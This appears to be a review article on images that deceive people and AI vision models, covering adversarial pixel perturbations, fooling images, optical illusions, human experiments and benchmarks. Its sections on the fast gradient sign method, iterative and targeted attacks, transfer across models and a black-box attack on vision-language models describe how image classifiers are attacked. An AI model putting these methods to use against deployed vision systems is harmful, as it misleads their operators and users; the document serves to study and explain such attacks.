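# How people and AI vision systems are fooled by different kinds of deceptive images

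## What counts as a deceptive image, and how susceptibility is measured

A deceptive image is one that leads a person or a model to a wrong answer about what it shows or whether it is genuine. A model here is a trained AI system that takes an image and returns a label or an answer. Psychologists have long used deceptive images, especially optical illusions, to study how human vision works. Computer scientists began studying them in the early 2010s, when they found that tiny changes to a photograph could make an otherwise accurate model mislabel it.

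The best-known picture that fools a model but not people is a photograph of a panda. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) added a faint pattern to the photograph, computed to mislead GoogLeNet, an image-recognition network of the time. The pattern changed each pixel by about the smallest step that an ordinary 8-bit image can record. GoogLeNet then labelled the panda a gibbon, though people see the same panda before and after. The survey *Adversarial Examples* (2017) reprints the picture. Researchers call such a picture an adversarial image, and the added pattern a perturbation.

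In the checker shadow illusion, created by the vision scientist Edward Adelson (1995), a shadow falls across part of a checkerboard. Square A, in full light, looks much darker than square B, in the shadow, but both are the same grey. Anyone can check this with the eyedropper tool in Photoshop, as the Perceptual Science Group @ MIT's *More Evidence* page suggests. The tool shows 120-120-120 for both squares, but they still look different to viewers who have checked.

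### Who sets the correct answer

Both pictures are deceptive because each produces an answer that differs from the correct one. A tired observer (a person who judges images in an experiment) may press the wrong button on any picture, but such a slip doesn't make the picture deceptive. Something in a deceptive image causes the wrong answer, so the error recurs.

The definition requires someone to specify the correct answer. For the panda image, the correct answer is the object that was photographed. Experimenters give the altered copy the same label as the original, which is safe only if the change is too small to turn the object into something else. In their tests on handwritten digits, Goodfellow and colleagues let each pixel change by up to a quarter of its full range. They argued that people can still read the digits because nearly all the pixels are either ink or blank.

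The standard for the checker shadow is a physical measurement of light, but that choice of standard is open to dispute. A white surface in shadow can send less light to the eye than a black surface in full light, so a visual system has to allow for shadows to identify the colours of objects. The Perceptual Science Group @ MIT's *Explanation* of the figure therefore treats the effect as a success of human vision, which measures light poorly but has a different purpose. A commentary titled *Adelson's Checker-shadow illusion* adds that viewers asked "which is brighter" sensibly judge the material of the squares. Their answer is correct if the question is about paint, so the image deceives them only if the question is about light.

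Some images, such as a field of coloured static, have neither an object to identify nor a property to measure, so experimenters treat what most human viewers see as the correct answer. *HumanSightBench* (Su, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a test of visual questions that people find easy, kept a question only if three annotators independently answered it correctly. This gives clear answers, but the test can't measure how often people are fooled because the selection removes questions they get wrong.

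Faulty image labels can cause reasonable answers to be counted as errors. In *Behavioral differences between humans and machines arise early in visual processing*, Klein, Brendel and Wichmann (2026) re-examined 788 undistorted photographs that at least one person had misclassified in earlier experiments. At least 74 of them (about 9%) had ambiguous or otherwise faulty labels, so the apparent human errors on those photographs came from the labels.

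Experiments on people and machines have concentrated on six kinds of image:

| Kind of image | What changes | Intended target | Can a person see the change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small pixel changes | Many pixels, each by a tiny computed amount | Models | Usually not |
| Meaningless or ambiguous images | The picture holds no recognizable object, or allows several readings | Models | Yes, the oddity is plain |
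| Silhouettes and wrong surfaces | Surface detail disappears, or comes from a different object | Neither; the image tests whether a judge relies on outline or surface | Yes |
| Optical illusions | The shading, layout or context around a shape | People | The whole picture is in view, but people misjudge part of it |
| Camouflage and hiding patterns | An object blends into its background, or carries a pattern that disrupts detection software | People and animals (camouflage); models (patterns) | Camouflage, only after finding the object; patterns, yes |
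| Generated faces and altered medical scans | Software invents a whole face, or adds or removes a detail such as a tumour | People, and sometimes screening software | Often not |

These experiments involve two questions: what an image shows, and whether it is genuine, which depends on its history. An observer can get one right and the other wrong. Someone looking at the altered panda names the animal correctly but has no idea that anyone tampered with the file. Someone looking at a generated face correctly reports a smiling woman but wrongly takes her for a real one. An altered scan raises both questions, because the doctor wants to know whether the patient has a tumour, and the scan is misleading about that only because it is not genuine. When a study reports only that people "were fooled", the phrase can refer to either kind of error.

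### How a model turns an image into an answer

A model receives a picture as a grid of numbers, usually three for each pixel (red, green and blue). A convolutional network slides small filters across this grid, each a table of weights a few pixels wide. At every position the network multiplies the pixels by the weights and adds up the results. The total is high where the picture contains the pattern the filter matches, such as an edge between dark and light. The totals form a new grid, and the next layer runs its own filters over that one. Later layers respond to textures and then to parts of objects. The last layer gives a score to every category the network was trained to recognise (a thousand of them in ImageNet-1k, a standard collection of labelled photographs), and the category with the highest score is the answer. Information flows mostly in one direction, from pixels to label. Klein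 and colleagues note that the filters resemble the small regions of the visual field to which cells in the visual cortex respond.

A vision transformer cuts the image into square patches and processes them in parallel. Its central operation, attention, computes how much information each patch takes from every other patch. Opposite corners of the image can therefore affect each other from the first layer, whereas a convolutional network needs many layers to connect them.

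Vision-language models process text as well as images. One influential type, CLIP, has one network for images and another for captions. The versions that Klein and colleagues tested had been trained on 400 million captioned images to give each picture and its caption similar strings of numbers. To classify a photograph, CLIP compares it with a sentence like "An image of a dog" for each category and picks the closest match. In the models behind chat assistants, an image network converts the picture into "visual tokens", chunks of numbers that a language model processes together with the user's question to write a reply. The reply can depend on the wording of the question, or on what is usually true of such scenes, as well as on the pixels. For this reason, Su and colleagues excluded any question that could be answered without the picture.

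These families also vary a good deal internally. Klein and colleagues tested ten networks on noisy and blurred photographs, and accuracy varied so widely that they warn against generalizing about neural networks.

### Chance level, forced choice and viewing time

Most experiments on what an image shows use forced choice, in which the observer has to pick from a fixed list that doesn't include "I don't know". This method can detect faint impressions that an observer would never volunteer. Observers can also be right by luck, so researchers need to compare every score with the chance level, the score expected from guessing. The chance level is 50% with two options and 12.5% with the eight that Klein and colleagues used. *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (Xu, Dickens and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed data in which people chose among sixteen categories, so the chance level was about 6%.

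A score at chance suggests that the observer got nothing usable from the picture. A score well below chance is stronger evidence of deception, because the picture must be steering people towards a particular wrong answer. Xu and colleagues found that human accuracy was significantly above chance in 54 of 65 distortion conditions. In the most extreme conditions, people were only guessing, so a model's failure there is little evidence of a difference between people and models. They also propose measuring a distortion by its effect on human accuracy. Their score is average human accuracy on the distorted images minus the average on undistorted images, divided by the spread of the undistorted scores. Accuracy is measured on a logit scale, which stretches out differences near 0% and 100%. A blur and a loss of contrast that hurt people's accuracy equally then count as equally severe, even if they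 change the pixels by different amounts.

Human accuracy also depends heavily on viewing time. Klein and colleagues flashed photographs for between 8.3 and 267 milliseconds, followed each with a burst of visual noise to cut off further processing, and in the main experiment gave people 800 milliseconds to respond. Observers were guessing at 8.3 milliseconds, reached about 40% accuracy at 17, and got 94.65% of the undistorted pictures right at 267. The networks in the study had no equivalent of viewing time, since each image passed through them once. Any claim that people resist a certain image therefore applies only to the viewing times tested.

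*On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* takes up the psychologist Chaz Firestone's distinction between performance, the score under the conditions of the test, and competence, the underlying ability. If people and AI systems are tested under unequal conditions, their performance can differ even when their competence doesn't. Overall scores also don't show which images were misjudged, so some researchers compute error consistency, the degree to which two judges fail on the same images beyond what their accuracies alone would produce.

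### Sensitivity and bias

Plain accuracy can be a badly misleading measure of how well viewers judge whether an image is genuine. A viewer who calls every face real will get all the real faces right without being able to tell them from fakes. Signal detection theory addresses this by separating sensitivity, written d′, from bias.

Sensitivity and bias can be defined in a model where each face gives the viewer some amount of evidence that it is fake. The amounts for real and fake faces form two overlapping bell curves, with a higher average for fake faces. Sensitivity is the distance between the peaks of the curves, in standard deviations. Bias is where the viewer draws the line between "real" and "fake". Both can be calculated from the hit rate H, which here is the share of fake faces that the viewer calls fake, and the false-alarm rate F, which is the share of real faces that the viewer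 calls fake.

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.2) is about −0.84. The second quantity, c, measures bias. It is zero for a viewer who favors neither answer and positive for one who is reluctant to say "fake".

Suppose a viewer calls 50 of 100 fake faces fake, and 20 of 100 real faces fake. The viewer's sensitivity, d′, is 0 − (−0.84) ≈ 0.84, and c is about 0.42, which is a bias towards answering "real". The viewer is right 65% of the time. Someone with the same sensitivity and no bias would call about 66 of the fake faces and 34 of the real faces fake, and be right 66% of the time. The two viewers are almost equally accurate, but the first misses about 16 more fakes, which matters a great deal if the aim is to stop fakes.

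Real viewers can do much worse. Pehlivanoglu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Is this real?*, showed 2,203 students 200 faces each, half generated by software. The students called 67% of the real faces real, but also 69% of the fake ones. By the formulas above, those pooled rates give a d′ of about −0.06 and a c of about 0.47, which means the students showed no ability to tell the two apart and a marked lean towards "real". The study itself measured sensitivity by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a real face gets a higher "real" rating than a fake one. The average AUC was 0.53, where guessing gives 0.5.

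Software also has biases. In the same study, a detector called FaceForensics flagged 83% of the fake short videos, but also 86% of the genuine ones.

### Machine vision in late 2026

A model's ability to handle deceptive images depends partly on how well it sees ordinary ones. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tests 18 models on 544 elementary questions. One question is how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. According to *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026), 316 of the questions include an image. The questions come in families of four close variants, and under the strictest scoring a model earns credit for a family only if it answers all four correctly on each of four tries.

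The five best models got 96% to 98% of single tries right, but they averaged 85.8% on the strict measure, which requires all sixteen answers to be correct. If errors fell at random, a model that is right 97% of the time would get all sixteen right only about 61% of the time, so the errors must cluster on particular questions. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers across the exam, and extra reasoning helped far less with perception than with text. In Rojas's breakdown, 31% of wrong answers came from misjudging a position, direction or path, and 23% came from miscounting objects.

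Faisal (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* that human raters averaged 90.8% on a single attempt at the original question in each family, while the best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, got 97.8% on the full set. Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five earlier models had got it wrong at least once, so the exam oversamples known model weaknesses.

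Su and colleagues selected questions even more strictly for HumanSightBench, removing those that models had already mastered. GPT-6 Astra, the best of eight models, solved 65.6% of the remaining questions within three tries, but only 27.5% of those on counting. The same model scored higher than people on some spatial judgments in *FlowBench* (2026). It correctly answered 94.2% of questions about relations such as left and right or nearer and farther, compared with 87.2% for people, though the model and the people answered different subsets of the questions. People outperformed models by the widest margin in *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026), whose tasks involve scanning a whole picture or following a path through it. Three people averaged 96.1%, while GPT-5.5, the best model in that July test but since superseded, solved 9 of 85 tasks (10.6%).

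Larger models may close much, but perhaps not all, of this gap. *Not All Error Yields to Scale* (2026) fitted curves to the error rates of five series of vision-language models and extrapolated them to unlimited model size and visual tokens. For perception tasks, 72% of the curves fell to practically zero error, while 20% levelled off at an error rate of 20% or more.

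## Small pixel changes computed to mislead a network

The pattern that made GoogLeNet label a panda a gibbon looks like static, but a calculation set the direction of every pixel change in it. The calculation uses the gradient, which is also the main tool for training networks. During training, a formula called the loss, L, measures how bad the network's answer is. The loss is near zero when the network gives the correct label a high probability, and large when that probability is low. The gradient is a list of slopes, one for each weight in the network, showing how the loss changes when that weight increases slightly. Training software moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss.

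In this field, an attacker is anyone who computes a misleading image, usually a researcher. The attacker keeps the weights fixed and computes the slopes for the pixels instead.

### From gradient to perturbation

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy made the panda image with a one-step recipe, the fast gradient sign method:

x' = x + ε·sign(∇L)

Here x is the original image, x' is the altered one and ∇L is the list of slopes for the pixels. The attacker's software works through four steps:

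1. Run the image through the network and compute the loss for the correct label.
2. Work backwards through the layers to find out, for each colour value in the image, whether a small increase would raise or lower the loss.
3. Keep only the sign of each slope, +1 or −1.
4. Multiply the signs by ε, the size of the change, and add the result to the image.

Every colour value then moves by ε, up or down, whichever makes the network's answer worse.

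The recipe treats the slopes as fixed, but they change as the image changes. Most later attacks therefore take many small steps and recompute the slopes after each one. If a colour value moves more than ε from its original value, the software resets it to the limit. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, used steps of 2 levels on the 0–255 scale of an ordinary image file. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, also rotated, resized and shifted the image at random during the computation, so that the perturbation would still work on different screens and at different viewing angles. Optimizing over many viewpoints also helps printed patterns mislead a camera.

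### Why tiny changes add up

A typical network takes an image of 224 × 224 pixels with three colour values each, or 150,528 numbers between 0 and 1. The smallest step that an 8-bit file can record is 1/255. Suppose that a category's score were simply a weighted sum of these numbers, with weights averaging 0.01 in size, some positive and some negative. If each number moves by 1/255 in the direction of its weight's sign, every change pushes the score up, and the total is

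150,528 × 0.01 × 1/255 ≈ 5.9

Networks turn scores into probabilities with an exponential function, so raising one category's score by 5.9 multiplies its odds against the rest by about 365. A category that started at a probability of 1% would end up at about 79%.

Random noise of the same size barely changes the score, because about half of its changes raise the score and half lower it. If every weight has a size of exactly 0.01, the typical net shift is √150,528 × 0.01/255, or about 0.015, which is almost 400 times smaller than the shift from a computed pattern. An accurate network can therefore classify visibly grainy images correctly and still fail on a computed pattern that nobody notices. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that real networks, though not weighted sums, behave enough like them under small changes to the image for this arithmetic to explain the effect.

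### Targeted attacks, transfer and robust models

An untargeted attack changes the pixels to raise the loss for the correct label, and any wrong answer counts as success. In a targeted attack, the attacker chooses a wrong label and changes the pixels to lower the loss for that label, so the plus sign in the formula becomes a minus.

Both versions need the network's weights, which an attacker often doesn't have. The attacker can use a different model instead, because an image made to fool one model often fools another. This is called transfer. According to Elsayed and colleagues, earlier researchers had seen transfer between networks with different designs and training data, and even from a convolutional network to a decision tree, which works on quite different principles. Transfer improves if the attacker computes the perturbation against several models at once. Veerabadran and colleagues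 discuss a proposal by Ilyas and colleagues that adversarial images arise from features that help to predict the label in photographs but don't cause an object to be what it is. Models trained on similar photographs could learn the same features, and so be fooled by the same images.

The standard defence is adversarial training. In each round the software attacks the current version of the network, then trains it to label the attacked images correctly. The result is a robust model, meaning one whose answer small perturbations seldom change. Even so, *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) lists four strong robust models whose accuracy falls from 71–80% on ordinary photographs to 42–62% when an attacker may change each colour value by up to 4/255. Training a network to match activity in the human visual system as well as to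 label photographs can also make it more robust. In *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages*, robustness was greater in networks matched to later regions of the visual pathway.

### Whether people notice the change

People can see many of the larger perturbations but not the smallest ones. For *An h-space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-shot Personalization* (2025), 26 volunteers looked at pairs of face photographs and said which one was perturbed, or that they were the same. When perturbations were limited to 4/255, the volunteers were right 35% of the time, close to the 33% expected from guessing. At a limit of 8/255, they were right 60.8% of the time.

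*Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026) describes an attack on vision-language models that works without access to their inner workings. Viewers who knew that some images had been altered flagged 42% of the altered ones when the perturbation limit was ε = 16 (on the 0–255 scale) and 27.4% when it was ε = 8. Without the false-alarm rates, these figures don't show how well viewers could distinguish altered images from unaltered ones. Visibility also depends on the attack method. When viewers had to pick the 20 most altered-looking images out of 40, all with a limit of 16, they picked 84% of those made by one older attack and about 30% of those made by the newest.

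An observer can notice a perturbation without misreading the picture. Four studies tested whether people misread it.

### Digits, with no time limit

In *Human Decisions on Targeted and Non-Targeted Adversarial Samples* (2018), Harding, Rajivan and colleagues tested 300 people online in each of two experiments. Participants named handwritten digits in images 28 pixels square and could look for as long as they liked before answering.

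One experiment used a targeted attack that changes only the most influential pixels. People named 94.2% of the altered digits correctly, compared with 96.8% of the unaltered ones. The other experiment used the fast gradient sign method, and people's accuracy fell from 97.8% on unaltered digits to 82.7% on altered ones. Harding and colleagues concluded that untargeted perturbations interfere more with human perception than targeted ones.

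The size of the changes makes that conclusion doubtful. If turning one black pixel white counts as 1, the targeted attack changed the average digit by a total of 54, and the fast gradient sign method changed it by 296.1. Averaged over 784 pixels, those totals are about 7% and 38% of each pixel's range. The researchers had also picked the most heavily altered images available from each method. A digit under that much grey is hard to read whatever the pattern, and neither experiment tested random noise of equal strength for comparison. Harding and colleagues mention the size of the change as a possible cause.

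Participants also rated how similar two images looked, on a scale from 0 to 10. For digits altered by the targeted attack, the ratings fell steadily as the amount of change grew, but this had no significant effect on whether people named the digit correctly. Participants evidently noticed the alterations but could still read the digits.

### Photographs, flashed briefly

Elsayed and colleagues designed their perturbations to be as likely as possible to fool people. They computed each perturbation against ten convolutional networks at once, and added a layer to each network that blurred the picture towards its edges, as the eye does. They let pixel values change by up to 32 levels out of 255, which people can see. For the main comparison, they kept only images that fooled all ten networks.

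The 38 observers saw each photograph for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by a rapid series of high-contrast noise patterns. They then chose between two categories: cat or dog, spider or snake, broccoli or cabbage. The short exposure caused some mistakes even on unaltered pictures, so a small effect of the pixel changes could show up in the scores. It also left the brain little time to send feedback from later visual areas to earlier ones, a kind of feedback the networks lacked.

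For the control images, the researchers flipped each perturbation upside down before adding it to the same photograph. This kept the pattern's strength and texture, but the pattern no longer lined up with the object. In tests on two networks outside the original ten, the flipped perturbations changed the networks' answers on at most 1.5% of images, while the upright ones fooled the networks on 57% to 89%, depending on the categories.

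People made more mistakes with the upright perturbations than with the flipped ones. Veerabadran and colleagues reported the same experiment again five years later and put the difference in error rate at between 4 and 9 percentage points. Accuracy was lower with the upright perturbations in only 61 of 91 cases, where each case is one observer's results for one pair of categories.

The upright pattern might still cause more errors only because it hides important parts of the object. To test this, a further condition left the correct answer out of the choices. For example, an observer might see an aeroplane perturbed towards "dog" and have to answer cat or dog. In all three pairs of categories, people chose the targeted category significantly more than half the time. Hiding parts of the object can't easily explain this, since the correct answer wasn't one of the choices. The bias was significant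 in people's quicker answers but not in the slowest third.

Elsayed and colleagues also considered whether they had fooled people or had turned the picture into a picture of something else. They argued that the true category hadn't changed, because people with unlimited time generally still see the original object. This also limits their result to people who have little time to look. Veerabadran and colleagues later ran a cat-or-dog test with 50 people and no time limit, and found an error rate of 13.5% with the upright perturbations and 8.9% with the control images. They acknowledge that some of the effect in the earlier study may come from covering up useful detail.

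### Pairs of photographs, viewed at leisure

Veerabadran and colleagues tested much smaller perturbations, between 2 and 16 levels, with no time limit. Under those conditions the original object determines almost every answer, so they showed observers two altered copies of the same photograph side by side and asked which looked more like, say, a cat. Since both copies showed the same object, only the perturbations could make one look more like a cat than the other.

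They ran this test in three versions, with about 390 people in each:

- Both copies showed a member of the named category. One perturbation strengthened the networks' "cat" score for a cat photograph, and the other weakened it.
- The photograph showed something else. One copy carried a perturbation towards the named category and the other carried its mirror image.
- The photograph again showed something else, and each copy carried a perturbation towards a different category. Some blocks of trials asked about one category and some about the other.

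In all three, people chose the copy that the networks favored more often than chance, by 3 to 7 percentage points when averaged over all perturbation sizes. The effect grew with ε and was already reliable when ε was 2 levels out of 255.

Each version has a weakness that another covers. A perturbation might make a cat look more cat-like just by sharpening the picture. The mirror-image control matches the strength of the pattern but not how visible it is on that photograph, and people did find the copies with the unflipped patterns more distorted. Asking about two categories addresses both problems, because observers saw the same pair and their choice changed with the question. The drawback is that observers have to answer odd questions on which people have no settled view, such as which of two omelettes looks more like a cat.

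The study also compared convolutional networks with attention-based networks. When people saw one perturbation from each, they more often chose the attention-based one as closer to the named category. The attention-based perturbations tended to follow the edges of objects, and people's preferences correlated weakly (0.16) with the difference in edges.

### Steering people with robust models

Changing the model that guides the attack produces the largest effects on people. *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo, 2023) reports an experiment in which 119 people saw photographs for 200 milliseconds each, with no noise afterwards, and picked one of nine animal categories with no time limit. The perturbations came either from a standard network or from robust versions of it.

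These researchers capped the total change instead of the change to each colour value. They measured the total by squaring all the changes, adding them up and taking the square root. On this scale two ordinary photographs are typically about 130 apart, and people's answers hold steady under random changes of up to about 30, less than a quarter of that distance. A perturbation of size 30, spread evenly, would move each colour value by about 20 levels out of 255, which is more than the maximum of 16 in the side-by-side test.

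Perturbations from the standard network barely affected people. When perturbations of size 30 came from a robust model, about 90% of answers no longer named the original animal. In the targeted version, people chose the target category 60% of the time, compared with 11% expected from guessing. Blending in part of a real photograph of the target animal, with the same cap on total change, had no effect. The method also worked on starting images outside the nine categories, such as photographs from social media (55%), and on random static (70%). Varying the viewing time between 100 and 800 milliseconds made little difference.

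Attacks on a robust model work better on people than attacks on a standard network, probably because the robust model has been trained to resist changes too faint to mean anything to a person. Those faint changes are enough to alter a standard network's answer. To fool a robust model, an attack has to change something larger, such as the outline of an ear or the texture of fur, and people use those features too.

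Computed pixel changes can also help people recognize images. *L-WISE* (Talbot, Kreiman and colleagues, 2024) reversed the attack by using a robust model to strengthen an image's correct category. In a test where 62 people identified 16 kinds of animal from images flashed for 17 milliseconds, the changes raised accuracy from 75% to as much as 84%. Standard photo enhancement, including the automatic setting in Adobe's Lightroom, had no significant effect even though it changed the pixels more. The method also helped novices learn to identify four moth species. Those who trained on enhanced photographs, with the enhancement fading as training went on, later identified 58% of unaltered photographs, against 47% for a control group.

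Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs*, generated digits that could be read as either of two numbers, such as 3 or 7, and collected answers from 246 people. They then fitted a model to each of 18 new participants and generated digits meant to look like one number to one person and another number to a partner. These digits split pairs between the two intended numbers only about 3 percentage points more often than digits not made for a particular pair. When a pair did split this way, each person saw the number intended for them about 12 points more often. The personal models had therefore captured only a little about each participant.

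Faint image changes can also alter neural activity in monkeys. Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues (2025), in *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations*, recorded from a late stage of the visual system in three macaques. They fitted a model to the recordings overnight and used it to design faint perturbations that would raise activity at chosen recording sites without affecting neighbouring ones. One site that normally fired 54 to 294 times a second in response to the unaltered photographs averaged 514 with the altered ones. The model ranked easy and hard targets roughly correctly but overestimated the size of the effects. The experiment measured neural activity, so it does not show what the monkeys thought they were looking at.

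### Shared features, or an effect too small to matter

One reading of the results is that people and models respond to some of the same features, which the perturbations exploit in both. Another is that the effect on people is too slight to count as being fooled. Directly comparing the size of the effect on people and on models helps to decide between these readings.

| Experiment | Size of change | Effect on people | Effect on models |
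|---|---|---|---|
| Harding and colleagues, targeted attack on digits | About 7% of each pixel's range on average | Accuracy 94.2%, against 96.8% unaltered | Two attacks fooled 97% to 99.9% in their developers' own tests |
| Harding and colleagues, fast gradient sign method | About 38% of each pixel's range on average | Accuracy 82.7%, against 97.8% unaltered | As above |
| Elsayed and colleagues, brief flash | Up to 32 levels of 255 | Error rate 4 to 9 points higher than with flipped patterns | Fooled 57% to 89% of the time |
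| Veerabadran and colleagues, two target categories | Up to 2 levels of 255 | 52% chose as predicted (chance 50%) | 85.3% chose as predicted |
| Gaziv and colleagues, robust model | Total of 30, or about 20 levels if spread evenly | About 90% of answers changed | Same disruption at about half the size |

The model figures in the Elsayed and Veerabadran rows come from networks that, like the people, were not used to compute the perturbations. That makes people's 52% and the network's 85.3% the fairest comparison available. If people split evenly whenever the perturbation had no influence, a score of 52% means it decided about 4% of their choices. The same calculation gives about 71% for the network. Some observers were presumably inattentive, which pulls scores towards 50%, but Veerabadran and colleagues consider that a minor factor. They put more weight on differences such as the networks'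 narrower training and lack of feedback connections.

Small perturbations computed from standard networks do affect people, but calling the effect deception is a stretch. The side-by-side test had no wrong answer, since neither omelette was a cat. When people had to classify a single altered photograph, they made few errors even at 16 levels. The clear increases in errors came from larger, visible changes. These occurred in the brief flashes and, with no time limit, in the later cat-or-dog test and on the digits altered by the fast gradient sign method.

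Even so, a weak effect in a predictable direction is evidence that people and networks share some features. Noise that only made the picture less clear wouldn't push people towards "dog" when the photograph showed an aeroplane, or reverse their choice when the question changed. In the side-by-side tests, the images that swayed people most also tended to sway a separate network, although the correlations were low (0.13 to 0.29).

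The robust-model effects are substantial, but they again raise the question of whether the altered image still shows what it did before. Elsayed and colleagues could say that their altered spider was still a spider because people who had time to look saw one. When most people see a dog in an altered picture of a frog, whether they view it for 100 milliseconds or 800, the main reason to call it a frog is that the original picture showed one. Some of these images are probably better described as redrawn with small changes than as deceptive photographs. It is still surprising that such small changes are enough, since random changes of the same size don't affect people's answers.

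The robust-model results also don't show that robust models see as people do, because an attack needs only some overlap between the two. *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes* (2025), which used human brain scans, found that small perturbations exposed brain-like coding in robust models but not in standard ones. But *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* compared nine robust models with recordings from monkey visual cortex and found that they were no more similar to the brain than ordinary networks were. The robust models' similarity to the brain averaged 0.27, compared with 0.69 for their similarity to one another. Reznik and colleagues also found that robust models predicted people's answers at about chance on images designed to make the models disagree.

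Elsayed's and Veerabadran's teams both raise the possibility of altering a politician's photograph to make the face seem more or less trustworthy. A shift of two percentage points could matter across millions of viewers, but both teams asked participants about objects and animals, and neither tested judgments of character.

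## Meaningless and ambiguous images that networks name with confidence

In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) started with random noise or simple patterns rather than photographs and produced images that a network labelled "robin" or "baseball" with more than 99% confidence. Some look like television static and others like abstract wallpaper. The researchers described the images as totally unrecognizable to people but didn't test this on anyone, and psychologists have since disagreed about whether it is true.

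### Breeding an image

Their main method is a computer version of selective breeding. The software keeps a gallery with one place for each category the network can name, and repeats three steps many thousands of times:

1. Copy an image from the gallery and alter the copy at random.
2. Run the altered copy through the network and note its confidence in every category.
3. If the copy scores higher than the current image for any category, put it in that place.

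The look of the result depends on how the software stores an image. In the direct version, each pixel has its own numbers, which change independently, so the images keep looking like static. In the indirect version, the software stores a formula that turns a pixel's position into a colour. Changing the formula can alter the whole picture, which produces stripes, symmetry and repeated motifs. Users of the website Picbreeder have evolved recognizable pictures of familiar things from formulas of this type by choosing which images to breed from. Nguyen and colleagues had hoped that selection by a network would also produce recognizable pictures.

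They made a further set by following the gradient, as in the attacks on photographs, but from a nearly blank image.

A network that reads handwritten digits reached a median confidence of 99.99% within 200 generations, for both static and patterned images. AlexNet, trained on 1.3 million photographs, was harder to fool with static. Its median confidence was only 21.59% after 20,000 generations, though the images for 45 categories passed 99%. For patterned images, its median reached 88.11% after 5,000 generations, about the same as its confidence on real photographs.

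The patterned images often contain a fragment of the object. The "baseball" has red stitching on white, the "starfish" has orange against blue, and the "remote control" has a grid of buttons. When the researchers erased some of the repeated fragments, AlexNet's confidence often fell slightly, so the extra copies had been raising it. A network that relied on an object's overall arrangement should have become less confident as copies were added.

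Other networks respond to many of the same fragments. When the researchers trained AlexNet twice from different random starting weights, each version gave the intended label to about 64% of the images bred for the other. Between AlexNet and GoogLeNet, which have different designs, the figure was about 20%, still far above the 0.1% expected from guessing randomly among a thousand labels.

### Why the confidence is so high

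Networks like AlexNet are discriminative, meaning they are trained only to tell categories apart. They assign every possible image to some category, including images unlike any photograph. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that their images lie far from both the boundaries between categories and the training photographs.

The percentages are also easy to misread. AlexNet's confidences always add up to 100% across its thousand labels, which don't include "none of these". A confidence of 99% for "baseball" therefore means that the image contains much more evidence for a baseball than for any of the other 999 categories, but the image may still not look much like a baseball.

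Retraining with an added category for fooling images did not help the digit network, which was as easy to fool after 15 rounds as before. It worked better for AlexNet, whose median confidence in new fooling images fell from 88.1% to 11.7%. But the retrained AlexNet also put 45 of 70 recognizable Picbreeder images in the new category, so it had partly learned to detect the style of the pictures.

Nguyen and colleagues thought that generative models might be harder to fool. As well as labeling an image, a generative model estimates how likely the image is to occur at all, so it could discount a confident label on an image unlike anything in its training data. In 2014 such models couldn't handle detailed photographs.

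### Can people guess the label?

Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, tested the claim about human eyes. They told people online that a machine had given surprising answers to some pictures, and asked them to guess those answers. Four of the eight tests used 48 of the patterned images, and one used static. The other three used altered digits, photographs and 3D objects. About 200 people took part in each of the first seven tests, and about 400 in the last.

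Zhou and Firestone mostly reported the share of participants who matched the network more often than chance. They gave the share of matching answers only for the first test. In *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers calculated that share for all eight tests.

| What people chose between | Chance level | Trials that matched the network | Participants above chance |
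|---|---|---|---|
| Patterned image: network's label or a random one | 50% | 74.2% | 98% |
| Patterned image: network's first or second choice | 50% | 61.6% | 91% |
| Patterned image: all 48 labels, guessing the machine's answer | 2.1% | 10.1% | 88% |
| Patterned image: all 48 labels, answering "What is this?" | 2.1% | 10.0% | 90% |
| Static: which of eight images fits a label | 12.5% | 29.0% | 81% |
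| Altered digit: nine digits, leaving out the true one | 11.1% | 16.0% | 89% |
| Photograph with a patch of noise: two labels | 50% | 73.5% | 87% |
| Altered 3D object: two labels | 50% | 59.6% | 83% |

The last two columns measure different things. With 48 images and 48 labels, a person guessing at random gets one match on average. Zhou and Firestone counted anyone with two or more matches as above chance, along with half of those who had exactly one. Dujmović and colleagues point out that by this rule, about 45% of people guessing at random would count as agreeing with the network. The actual figures, 88% and 90%, are well above that, so the effect is real, but it is small. People matched the network on about five of the 48 images, and none of the 335 participants in the two 48-label tests matched it on half.

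Press reports blurred this distinction. European Scientist's *humans can think like computers* reported that 91% of participants agreed with the machine's first choice, but didn't mention that they agreed on only about 62% of trials. VentureBeat's *humans can predict how machines misclassify adversarial images* (2019) said people were "on the same page with the machines most of the time". That is true of the tests with two labels, but with 48 labels people disagreed with the network about 90% of the time.

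The blog post *An Adversarial (re)Analysis of Zhou/Firestone 2019* counted only participants whose own scores were too high to attribute to chance. The share fell from 98% to 81% in the first test, from 91% to 31% in the second and from 88% to 47% in the third. This stricter count can miss people with a small but real advantage, which seldom reaches statistical significance in one person's answers. In the static test, where each person gave only eight answers, the share was 8%. The post found that people in the digit test often answered "8" whatever the network's label was, which looks more like a habit than insight into the network.

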